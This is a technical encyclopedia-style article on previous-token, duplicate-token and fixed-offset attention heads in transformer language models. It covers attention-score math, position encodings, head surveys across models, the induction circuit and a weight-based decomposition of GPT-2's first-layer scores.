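# Previous-token, duplicate-token and fixed-offset attention heads in transformers

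## How an attention head finds a token by position or by identity

Attention heads carry information between tokens, the pieces of text that a transformer language model reads and predicts. GPT-2 small, a closely studied 2019 model from OpenAI, has 144 heads. Most have no agreed one-line description, but a few appear to do something very simple. Some of these find their target by its position. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it, and a fixed-offset head attends mostly at one constant distance, most commonly one step back. Duplicate-token heads find their target by its identity, attending from a token to earlier copies of the same token. Other parts of the model use the output of both kinds, for example to repeat a phrase that occurred earlier in the text.

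### What a head computes

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries for GPT-2). A lookup table turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the token's residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains several attention heads working in parallel and, in most models, an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added, so information stays in it until a later component cancels it.

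At each position, a head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. The score that position i gives to position j is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, scaled by the size of the head:

s(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the number of dimensions in the head, often 64 or 128. The causal mask then removes every position to the right of i, so that no prediction can draw on text that comes after it. A function called softmax turns the remaining scores into attention weights:

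A(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σₘ exp s(i, m), summing over all positions m up to and including i

The weights are positive and add up to one. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O, and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices act only in pairs. The product of W_Q and W_K forms the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product of W_O and W_V forms the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from there. To justify the split, they proposed a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step). The term "previous-token head"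 therefore describes a head's QK circuit, and two heads with the same attention pattern can copy quite different things from the token they attend to.

Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero. Head 4.11, which some authors write as L4H11, is head 11 in layer 4.

### How word order enters the score

The score formula depends on i and j only through the vectors at those positions. As a result, without a position mechanism or a mask, shuffling the input of an attention layer only shuffles its output in the same way (Li 2026, *Position Encoding in Transformers*). Designers have added order information in several ways, which give a head different information for finding the previous token.

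Learned absolute position embeddings are trained vectors, one for each position, which the model adds to the token vectors at the input. GPT-2 and GPT-3 use them. The number of vectors is fixed, so the model has none for positions past the longest text it trained on.

In each layer that uses it, rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates every query and key by an angle proportional to its position (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021, *RoFormer*). Position then affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the distance between them. RoPE does not change the token vectors or the values.

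ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) gives each head its own fixed slope for this penalty, from 1/2 to 1/256 in a layer of eight heads. The steeper the slope, the more the head is limited to nearby text.

NoPE means no explicit position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model this way and reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) of 13.10, against 13.05 with learned embeddings. They conjectured that the causal mask lets the model infer position, because a model that can estimate how many tokens are visible from a position can estimate the position itself. A control experiment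 supports this conjecture. In models trained without a causal mask to fill in hidden words, leaving out the position encoding raised perplexity from about 4 to 147.

Newer models have generally moved away from GPT-2's method of encoding position. In Li's list of published designs, the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families use RoPE, while BLOOM and Falcon use ALiBi. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) calls RoPE the dominant encoding in modern language models. Some recent models mix methods. DeepSeek-V3 applies RoPE to only part of each query and key, and Kimi K3 uses no position encoding in its attention layers and relies on separate recurrent layers to convey order. Findings about heads in GPT-2 therefore may not apply to current models.

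With absolute embeddings, a little algebra separates position from identity. Write the input at position i as eᵢ + pᵢ, token vector plus position vector, and write W for the QK matrix. In the first layer the score, before scaling, is a sum of four terms:

(eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ W (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢᵀ W eⱼ + eᵢᵀ W pⱼ + pᵢᵀ W eⱼ + pᵢᵀ W pⱼ

The term eᵢᵀ W eⱼ compares the two tokens, and in a duplicate-token head it must be large when they are the same. The term pᵢᵀ W pⱼ compares their positions, and in a previous-token head it must be large when j = i − 1. The two mixed terms compare a token with a position, so they can raise the score for particular pairings of the two. The architecture allows a head to use more than one of these four terms.

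An attention head can use absolute position embeddings to find a token at a fixed relative distance. Elhage and colleagues explain how this works for embeddings built from sine and cosine waves, which a model can be given or can learn. Moving such an embedding one position along is equivalent to multiplying it by a fixed rotation matrix. If W contains that rotation, every query lines up with the key one position back, wherever the pair is in the text. Combining fast and slow waves makes the match precise. In Li's small worked example, the fastest pair of dimensions turns by one radian per position. Its agreement with the target is 1 at the right position and 0.54 one position away, but it rises back to 0.96 six positions away. The next pair turns ten times more slowly. Its agreement is still 0.995 one position away but falls to 0.83 at six positions, where the fast pair barely distinguishes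 the wrong position from the right one.

ALiBi alone cannot single out the preceding token. A head's positional kernel is the set of attention weights it would give to each position if the content were the same everywhere and only distance mattered. For the steepest slope in the eight-head scheme, in a long text, the kernel puts about 39% of the attention on the current token and 24% on the one before. A previous-token head in an ALiBi model must get the rest of its preference for the preceding token from the contents of the residual stream.

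### The three heads on one sentence

The tables below show idealised attention weights for the sentence "the cat saw the dog", which repeats "the". As in many experiments, a start marker comes before the sentence. Each row is the token that attends, and each column is a token it may attend to. Blank cells are positions the causal mask removes.

Previous-token head:

| | Start | the (1) | cat | saw | the (2) | dog |
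|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | | | | | |
| **the (1)** | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| **cat** | 0 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| **saw** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| **the (2)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| **dog** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Fixed-offset head with an offset of two:

| | Start | the (1) | cat | saw | the (2) | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | | | | | |
| **the (1)** | 1 | 0 | | | | |
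| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **saw** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **the (2)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| **dog** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Duplicate-token head:

| | Start | the (1) | cat | saw | the (2) | dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | | | | | |
| **the (1)** | 1 | 0 | | | | |
| **cat** | 1 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| **saw** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| **the (2)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
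| **dog** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positional heads produce a diagonal stripe that would be the same for any sentence of this length, while the duplicate-token pattern depends entirely on the words. Softmax makes each token's attention weights add up to one, so "cat", "saw" and "dog", which have no earlier copy, attend to the start marker in the table. Elhage and colleagues saw trained heads direct unused attention to certain tokens in this way. The value vectors at those tokens tend to be small, so the head moves little information even when the attention weight is close to one. They therefore often plotted attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector, which shows how large a vector the head moves from each position.

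*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) uses the names previous-token head and duplicate-token head in its study of how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people in a sentence is the indirect object. Heads with an offset of two or more are discussed less often. Elhage and colleagues reported often seeing heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back. They suggested that a model may have little need for heads that attend two back, because two previous-token heads in successive layers can carry information two positions forward.

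### How large a score lead a sharp head needs

A weight of exactly 1 is impossible, since softmax gives every visible position some share. How close a head can get depends on how far its target's score stands above the rest. Suppose n positions are visible, the preceding position has a lead of Δ, and all the other scores are equal. The preceding position then receives

A = exp Δ / (exp Δ + n − 1), which rearranges to Δ = ln(n − 1) + ln(A / (1 − A))

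With 100 visible positions, half the attention requires a lead of ln 99, about 4.6. Getting 99% requires twice that, about 9.2.

| Visible positions | Lead for 50% | Lead for 90% | Lead for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

These are leads after division by √d. In a head of 64 dimensions, the lead in the raw dot product must be eight times larger, or about 74 for 99% at 100 positions. The head can produce this lead with large weights or with closely aligned query and key vectors.

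A fixed lead gives the target a smaller share of attention as the text grows. The lead of 4.6 that gives 50% at 100 positions gives about 92% at 10 and only 9% at 1,000, so a head can look sharp on short test sentences and diffuse on long documents without any change in its weights. The lead also determines how much the words can alter that share. If a sentence's content raises or lowers the target's score by 2, the share at 100 positions varies between about 12% and 88% for a head with a lead of 4.6, but only between 93% and 99.9% for a head with a lead of 9.2. The head with the larger lead is close to purely positional, even if content affects its scores just as much.

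### The induction circuit

Previous-token heads matter mostly because later heads use their output. In the standard example, a text contains A B and later A again, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. In "the cat saw the", A is "the" and B is "cat". A duplicate-token head at the second "the" attends to the first "the", which is one position before "cat", the word that would help.

Elhage and colleagues found how two heads work together to predict B at the end of a sequence like "A B … A" in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B attends to A and copies information about A into B's residual stream, which also carries B's own identity. In the second layer, an induction head at the later A forms its query from A. Its keys use the information about the preceding token, so the key at B matches the query and the head attends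 to B. Its OV circuit then copies B forward and raises the probability that B comes next.

The name for this kind of connection is K-composition: the output of one head becomes part of the keys of a later one. If x_A and x_B are the vectors for the two tokens, the later head computes its key at B from x_B + W_OV x_A, where W_OV belongs to the previous-token head. With W_QK for the later head's QK matrix, its score at B gains the term

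x_Aᵀ W_QK W_OV x_A

which is large if the combined matrix W_QK W_OV matches a token with itself. The identity test that a duplicate-token head applies to the tokens themselves is thus still there, shifted by one position. Q-composition and V-composition are the corresponding cases in which an earlier head feeds a later head's queries or values.

The circuit needs two layers, because a key can contain information about a preceding token only after an earlier head has moved it there. One-layer models therefore have no induction heads, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) note in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. The best evidence that the rule is general comes from random tokens. Elhage and colleagues gave their model an input containing the same random sequence three times, so that knowing which words usually follow which could not help, and the induction heads still attended to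 the token after the earlier copy.

The online walkthrough *Induction heads—illustrated* describes a second way to get the same result, through the queries. An earlier head copies positional information between tokens, and the later head uses it to calculate which position to attend to. In the natural version, a duplicate-token head at the later A copies the position of the first A, and the induction head attends to the token right after that first A. This requires position vectors in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but RoPE does not provide. The walkthrough adds that heads of this kind seem to form less easily.

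Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and MLPs, but that its principle survives. Even the two-layer model was more complex than first reported. Elhage and colleagues initially found that its induction heads drew on a single first-layer head, then discovered a bug in the software that produced their diagram. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

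### A full description or an average

Even the head at the centre of that two-layer model does not match the idealised table. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it "primarily attends to the previous token", and to a lesser extent to the current token and the one two back. Olsson and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their measurements of induction heads form a continuum, although some heads score clearly above chance.

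A previous-token head is usually measured by its previous-token score, the average attention from each token to the one before it over some test text. The duplicate score, used for duplicate-token heads, averages attention to the earlier copy of the token. A head with a previous-token score of 0.5 might give half its attention to the preceding token every time. It might also give nearly all its attention to that token in half of the cases, perhaps when that token is the first piece of a split word, and do something unrelated in the rest. These two heads would play different roles in any circuit, and removing them would have different effects. Evidence beyond the average score is therefore needed to determine whether "attends to the previous token" fully describes what such a head does or only labels its average behaviour.

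## Surveys of attention patterns in trained models

The most direct way to find previous-token and duplicate-token heads is to run a trained model on some text, record every attention weight, and average the weights by distance or by token match. Most published head counts come from such surveys, which can be done without a theory of how a head works. The counts depend heavily on the test text and the cut-off for counting a head. GPT-2 small, for example, has one, two, at least ten or 69 previous-token heads, depending on the criteria.

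### Translation encoders and BERT

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. They studied the encoder, which reads the source sentence and has no causal mask, so each token can attend in both directions. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell at one particular distance at least 90% of the time. In every positional head, that distance was one token, either back or forward, and the largest weight averaged more than 0.8. For the most part, these heads also contributed the most to the model's output, according to a method that traces a prediction back through the network.

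BERT, a 2018 Google model that learns by filling in hidden words, also reads in both directions. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each. Of its 144 heads, four gave more than half their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next token. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) plotted attention against distance for individual heads and found three in one early layer that gave almost none to later tokens. GPT-style models can't have next-token heads because the causal mask blocks attention to later tokens.

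Of the two 2019 definitions, Voita and colleagues' depends on how often a head gives a particular distance the most attention, and Clark and colleagues' on how much attention that distance receives on average. A head that always gives 15% of its attention to the preceding token and spreads the rest thinly meets only the first criterion. A head that gives the preceding token all its attention in 60% of cases and none in the others meets only the second. The translation heads, whose average weights are above 0.8, would meet both.

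Both studies also faced the problem that grammatically related words in ordinary text often sit at a predictable distance from each other. Clark and colleagues tested whether BERT's heads find grammatical partners and compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance. For nouns that modify other nouns, as in "stone wall", the best head found the partner 70.4% of the time, but always picking the next word was right 70.2% of the time. Accuracy on this relation therefore does not distinguish a grammatical head from a positional one. For direct objects, the best head scored 86.8% against 40.0% for the fixed-distance rule, so a fixed offset cannot explain that head's accuracy. Voita and colleagues called a head syntactic only if its accuracy beat that of always picking the word at the most common distance by at least 10%.

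### The repeated-random-token probe

Later surveys mostly avoid the problem by using meaningless text. The standard probe draws L tokens at random and presents the sequence twice, so that token i + L is the same as token i. In terms of the attention weights A(i, j), the previous-token score P and the duplicate score D of a head are

P = 1/(2L − 1) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summing over i from 2 to 2L

D = 1/L · Σ A(i, i − L), summing over i from L + 1 to 2L

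The duplicate score uses only the second half, because tokens in the first half have no earlier copy. Replacing i − L with i − L + 1 gives the induction score, the attention to the token after the earlier copy. Researchers average each score over many sequences. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses 128 sequences with L = 100 and tokens drawn from about 20,000 types. Accidental repeats are rare with these settings, at about one pair in every four sequences.

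Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, use 16 sequences with L = 128 and report that an untrained model scores about 0.006. A head that spread its attention equally over all visible tokens would have a similar average, 0.0054, in the second half of the sequence. A score of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, though it leaves most of the head's attention unexplained.

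Random tokens remove several cues that could make a head look positional. In ordinary text, the preceding token may be the first piece of the same word, a grammatical partner or an earlier copy of the current token. Common words such as "the" have many earlier copies at different distances, which makes a duplicate-token score hard to interpret. In the probe, each token has one earlier copy, and neighbouring tokens are not connected by grammar or meaning.

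The earlier copy in the probe is always exactly L positions back, so a head with a fixed offset of L would get a perfect duplicate score. Repeating the test with a different L would expose such a head. A more serious limitation is that random text contains no real words, so a head that attends back only to join the pieces of a split word might score close to zero on the probe and still be important in practice.

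Scores also change between kinds of real text. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found that the distribution of heads' average attention to the first token changes markedly when exam questions replace web text. A head that attends more to the first token has less attention left for the preceding one. In GPT-2 small, head 3.3 is among the clearest previous-token heads on ordinary prompts, judged by how much more attention a head gives to its strongest distance than to its next strongest. On random tokens, it is not among the ten heads with the highest previous-token scores.

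### One, two, ten or 69 heads in GPT-2 small

The loosest criterion is which distance receives the most attention on average. By this measure, 69 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads attend most to the previous token. Only head 4.11, which builds on the output of earlier, less precise heads, gives nearly all its attention to that token.

The random-token scores in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* show why the count is so sensitive to the cut-off:

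| Rank | Previous-token head | Score | Duplicate-token head | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.11 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.533 | 3.0 | 0.660 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 0.490 | 0.1 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.485 | 7.1 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.422 | 5.10 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.330 | 9.0 | 0.023 |

A cut-off of 0.5 gives two previous-token heads, and a cut-off of 0.3 gives at least ten. Below head 4.11, the scores fall so gradually that there is no natural cut-off. The duplicate-token scores drop sharply after the second head, so any cut-off between about 0.14 and 0.65 selects the same two heads.

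Fittschen and colleagues used both of these cut-offs, 0.3 for induction heads and 0.5 for previous-token heads, in a study of pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on a separate corpus before the main training. Their models had 127 million parameters, 144 heads and rotary encoding. They trained the same randomly initialised network three times without pre-pretraining, changing the token vectors, the order of the data and the tokenizer. Ten different heads passed the previous-token cut-off in at least one run, but none passed in all three. The reported overlap between runs implies that each run had four or five such heads. When the network was first trained on English, six heads passed in at least one run and two passed in all three.

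Other studies use lower thresholds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labels a head "previous token" if it gives the preceding position at least 0.20 of its attention on average and no other pattern comes close. It also uses "induction score" differently, to mean attention to the earlier copy of the current token, which is the duplicate-token pattern. Between 2% and 6% of heads meet the cut-off of 0.15 for this score.

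### Counts in other models

Several recent surveys cover other model families. The table gives their counts of previous-token heads together with the criterion behind each.

| Model | Position method | Heads | Previous-token heads | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Learned absolute | 144 | 4 | Average above 0.5, Wikipedia |
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 144 | 2 | Average above 0.5, random tokens |
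| BLOOM-560M | ALiBi | 384 | 10 or more | Average above 0.5, random tokens |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | RoPE | 336 | 10 or more | Average above 0.5, random tokens |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 128 | 8 (13) | Selectivity above 100 (50) |
| OLMo 1B | RoPE | 256 | 9 (11) | Selectivity above 100 (50) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | RoPE | 256 | 8 (12) | Selectivity above 100 (50) |
| Mistral-7B | RoPE | 1,024 | 214 | Preceding token is the top target, novels |

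The Pythia and OLMo counts come from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which measures a head's selectivity as its attention to a target position divided by a baseline for other positions. The paper gives the baseline as an even share of attention, which would limit the ratio to about 255 in the 256-token test sequences. Some reported ratios are in the millions, so the actual baseline must have been different. The ratios still rank heads within a model, but the cut-offs of 50 and 100 do not correspond to any known share of attention.

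Xu also found one extremely selective head in each of three smaller models: head 6.9 in a GPT-2-style model, 3.2 in Pythia 160M and 5.2 in Pythia 410M. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small fits the same pattern. Xu suggests each model may compress the operation into one near-perfect head. BLOOM-560M is a counterexample, with four heads scoring between 0.97 and 0.996 on random tokens, while the best head in Qwen2-0.5B scores 0.906. The model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) has one head, 1.1, that stands out on average, but many others also give the preceding token substantial attention.

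Seven of BLOOM's top ten previous-token heads are head number 0 in their layer, and none of the ten has a number above 5. Under ALiBi, head 0 has the steepest distance penalty, which seems to make it much better suited to attending to the previous token than most other heads. Duplicate-token heads differ more between models. Qwen2-0.5B has five that score above 0.6, whereas BLOOM's best scores 0.323.

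The largest survey found the least clear-cut attention patterns. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, tokens such as the start marker that absorb surplus attention. Oskin sorted the rest into a dozen categories. The preceding token was the top category for 214 heads, but few of them gave it most of their attention. Across all heads, the top category held a median of only 23% of the non-sink attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse.

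Oskin's result is hard to compare with the high scores in smaller models because the model, the text and the treatment of sinks all differ. Novels contain many more features than random tokens do that can draw a head's attention elsewhere. A random-token survey of Mistral-7B would help separate the effects of these differences.

### Depth and longer offsets

Previous-token heads are most common in the first half of a model, but not always in its first layers. In GPT-2 small, the ten heads with the highest previous-token scores are in layers 2 to 6 of 12. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model with latent attention, which compresses keys and values into a smaller shared vector. It found previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12. This order is consistent with the induction circuit, in which the previous-token head must come before the induction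 head.

There are many exceptions. BLOOM's top ten heads extend from layer 4 to layer 17 of 24, and Qwen2-0.5B's from layer 0 to layer 20. Xu reports that previous-token heads cluster in layers 0 to 3 of the 1B-class models, yet the most selective one in OLMo 1B is in layer 11. Late heads could still contribute to circuits in the layers above them, but attention patterns alone are not enough to identify those circuits. The main duplicate-token heads are in layers 0 and 3 of GPT-2 small and in layers 1 to 12 of Qwen2-0.5B.

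Heads with a fixed offset of two or more appear to be rare. Voita and colleagues allowed any distance in their definition but found only offsets of one. Xu's survey includes a "local" class, based on average attention to the tokens two to five back. A head that attends only to the token two back would average 0.25 on this measure, enough to pass the cut-off under the stated formula. In the GPT-2-style model and the two smaller Pythia models, none of the 30 heads that Xu's method ranked as most specialised belonged to the local class.

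Oskin's figures for Mistral-7B also show no preference for a particular longer distance. Dividing each band's share of non-sink attention by its width gives the average for a single position:

| Tokens back | Share of non-sink attention | Share per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| 2–8 | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| 9–16 | 6.4% | 0.8% |
| 17–64 | 12.7% | 0.3% |

Attention falls steadily with distance. Pooled figures could hide a few heads that attend sharply to a longer offset. There cannot be many whose strongest target is two to eight tokens back, though, because only 43 heads had a top category other than the preceding token, the current token, the band 17 to 64 tokens back, or distant content words. Most surveys do not score each distance separately, so the evidence that heads with sharp longer offsets are rare is weaker than the evidence that previous-token heads are common.

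### Lag analysis of GPT-2-style models

A single score cannot show how attention falls off around a target. Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, borrowed a method from research on human memory that measures recall as a function of lag, the distance from the last item recalled. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch and gave them N = 500 common tokens in random order, followed by an exact repeat. For one such sequence, the score at lag l is

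S(l) = 1/(N − 2|l|) · Σ a(N + s, s + l), summing over s from |l| + 1 to N − |l|

Here a is an attention score, which can take any value, unlike an attention weight. Lag is measured from the earlier copy of the current token, not from the current token itself, so a peak at lag 0 indicates a duplicate-token head and a peak at lag +1 indicates an induction head. Lag −1 is the token before the earlier copy, about 500 positions before the current token, so a peak there does not indicate a previous-token head.

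With the smaller training set, Wikitext-103, most heads systematically favoured some positions over others. Heads near the input favoured recent tokens and the start of the text, while those near the output favoured recent tokens and the tokens around the earlier copy. In heads whose attention peaked at +1, attention declined gradually over the next few tokens, with a time constant of about three. The decline was gradual only on that side of the peak. These heads therefore favour a short stretch of text after the earlier copy, whereas an ideal induction head would attend to a single token.

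The study also shows how a criterion based only on the peak can inflate a count. Mistry and colleagues called a head an induction head if its highest score between lags −10 and +10 was at +1. Four heads qualified before any training, and with 21 lags and 144 heads, chance would produce about seven. After training on Wikitext-103, 20 heads qualified, but their average induction score was only 0.0024, about three times the untrained level. The 69 heads in GPT-2 small are far too many to be chance, but they were counted with the same kind of criterion, which does not measure how strong the preference is.

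### Exceptions and unused attention

Most of these scores are averages, which can hide exceptions. Xu first labelled heads by their attention from the last position in the text, then repeated the measurement at five positions. In the GPT-2-style model, seven of the nine previous-token labels held at all five. A survey could also report the spread of a head's attention, or the fraction of tokens at which the preceding position receives the most attention, but most do not.

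High attention to a token also does not prove that the model uses information from that token. In several middle layers of BERT, more than half of the attention goes to the separator token that marks the end of each text. Clark and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each attention weight would affect the model's training loss, and found that from layer 5 onwards, changing attention to the separator would have almost no effect. They concluded that heads attend to the separator when their usual function does not apply.

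One partial correction is to multiply attention weights by the length of the value vectors, as Elhage and colleagues did in their plots. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) does this for all its attention scores and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the start marker and 0.1 to the preceding token, whose value vector is 20 times longer. The preceding token's corrected share is 2.0 / (0.9 + 2.0), or 69%. A survey using uncorrected weights would label this a start-marker head, although most of what it moves comes from the preceding token. The corrected share still measures only what the head writes to the residual stream, which later components may never use.

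Oskin tried to measure the usefulness of attention heads from their attention patterns alone. For the 16 heads in Mistral-7B with the most previous-token attention, the test measured whether the token they attended to, or the one after it, helped to predict the model's next word. Neither added much to a simple prediction from word statistics. This fits the view that previous-token heads gather information for later components and do not make predictions themselves, but it would also fit heads whose output has no effect. Distinguishing these two explanations requires changing a head's output and observing the effect on the rest of the model.

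## Position and content in GPT-2's previous-token heads, read from the weights

A survey shows where a head attends but not why. A head that gives most of its attention to the preceding token may be selecting that position, or it may be selecting words that often come just before the current one. Analysing the weights can separate these possibilities, and can do so exactly in the first layer of GPT-2 small, because the input there is only a token vector plus a position vector. First-layer scores favour a neighbourhood of positions rather than a single one. The heads that come closer to singling out the preceding token are mostly in later layers, and they do it indirectly, by favouring later positions in the sequence and giving less attention to the current token.

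### Six terms in a first-layer score

The four-term expansion given earlier omits GPT-2's layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters the attention layer, and its query and key bias vectors, which are the same for every input. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) derives an expansion that includes both.

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division can be merged into the query and key weights. With W_Q and W_K standing for the merged matrices and xᵢ for the input at position i divided by σᵢ, the query is W_Q xᵢ + b_Q and the key is W_K xⱼ + b_K. Their dot product has four parts. The two that contain b_K do not depend on j, so they add the same amount to every score in a row. Softmax ignores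 such a constant, which means that the key bias has no effect on attention at all. The other two parts are

xᵢᵀ W xⱼ + bᵀ xⱼ, where W = W_Qᵀ W_K and b = W_Kᵀ b_Q

Replacing xᵢ with (eᵢ + pᵢ) / σᵢ gives six terms:

s(i, j) = (eᵢᵀ W eⱼ + pᵢᵀ W pⱼ + eᵢᵀ W pⱼ + pᵢᵀ W eⱼ) / σᵢσⱼ + (bᵀ eⱼ + bᵀ pⱼ) / σⱼ

The model divides this score by √d, which is 8 in GPT-2 small. *DeBERTa* (2020) had already described the four-term split of scores by content and position, and used three of the terms to design a new attention layer. Kamoda and colleagues instead apply the split to an existing model.

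To measure how much each term matters, they subtracted it from the scores, recomputed the attention weights, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the new and original weights.

| Term | Depends on | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Token–token, eᵢᵀ W eⱼ | Both tokens | High: favours copies in some heads, likely word pairs in others |
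| Position–position, pᵢᵀ W pⱼ | Both positions | High: wave-shaped, highest near the current token |
| Token–position, eᵢᵀ W pⱼ | Current token, attended position | Low |
| Position–token, pᵢᵀ W eⱼ | Current position, attended token | Low |
| Bias–token, bᵀ eⱼ | Attended token only | High: often favours rare tokens |
| Bias–position, bᵀ pⱼ | Attended position only | High: rises steadily along the text |

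Because the two mixed terms are small, position and content contribute almost separately to the score. The bias–token term acts as a fixed preference for certain tokens. In head 0.7, its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68, so the head favours rarer tokens wherever they occur. The correlation is weaker in head 0.1, at −0.31.

### A slope and a wave

The bias–position term depends only on the attended position, so it cannot represent distance by itself. Over most of GPT-2's 1,024 positions it rises almost linearly, which would seem to favour the end of the text. The causal mask turns this into a preference for nearby tokens. If the term rises by a per position (after scaling), its value at j can be written as

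a·j = a·i − a·(i − j)

The part a·i is the same for every j, so it cancels in the softmax. This leaves a penalty proportional to distance, which is the rule ALiBi uses. GPT-2 therefore learned from data something close to the rule that ALiBi's designers built in.

Kamoda and colleagues plotted the position–position term for a current token at position 500 and found that it rises and falls in waves along the text and is also high near the current position. The shape of the position vectors makes both patterns possible. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* describes how these vectors form a spiral in their three most important dimensions. A spiral turns as it advances, so in principle a head can get either a wave or a steady slope from it.

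When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied softmax, the waves almost disappeared and attention was concentrated on the nearest tokens. Measured attention on web text matched this prediction for head 0.7 but not for head 0.1, in which the token–token term outweighs the position terms. After scaling, head 0.1's token–token scores range over about 22 units in a sample of the vocabulary, while its position–position scores range over about 5. The balance between position and content therefore has to be worked out for each head.

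A slope alone cannot produce previous-token attention, because it always gives the current token a higher score than the one before it. The first layer's position terms explain why heads attend locally, but something else must move the peak back by one token.

### Word pairs and repeated tokens

GPT-2's tokenizer splits many words into pieces, and Kamoda and colleagues were mainly interested in detokenization, the early-layer process that joins the pieces into a single representation of the word. To join "sapiens", for example, a head at "iens" must attend specifically to " sap". With "iens" as the current token, they computed its token–token score with all 50,257 vocabulary entries. In head 0.7, " sap" scored highest and "Al" second, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". The same head links "Einstein" to "Albert", "Korea" to "North", and "chloride" to "copper" and "sodium", so it covers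 names and compound terms as well as split words.

In head 0.1, by contrast, each token scores highest with itself, which appears as a bright diagonal in a grid of the head's token–token scores. This matching of identical tokens is the content-based part of a duplicate-token head's behavior.

Kamoda and colleagues tested whether each of the 12 first-layer heads gives higher token–token scores to the tokens that actually precede a given token in a large web corpus. Their measure, AUROC, is roughly the chance that a real predecessor, drawn in proportion to how often it occurs, scores higher than a random token. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 0.7 scored highest, at 0.88, and head 0.1 scored 0.40. A value below 0.5 makes sense for a duplicate-token head, since few words often appear twice in a row.

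A high AUROC shows that the weights contain a preference for common word pairs, but causal tests are needed to show that the model uses the head to build words. The explanation also implies that attention to nearby tokens should switch off for single-token words, which have no missing piece to fetch. Kamoda and colleagues note that they have not found where in the weights this happens.

### Positional kernels

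The positional kernel, a head's attention when only position matters, turns the separation of position and content into a single formula. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, approximates each first-layer key as a position part Pⱼ plus a part E(tⱼ) that depends on the token tⱼ. The kernel for a query qᵢ is

pos(j) = exp(qᵢ · Pⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · Pₘ / √d)

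and the content factor is c(tⱼ) = exp(qᵢ · E(tⱼ) / √d). Because softmax turns sums into products, the attention weight becomes

A(i, j) = pos(j) c(tⱼ) / Σₘ pos(m) c(tₘ)

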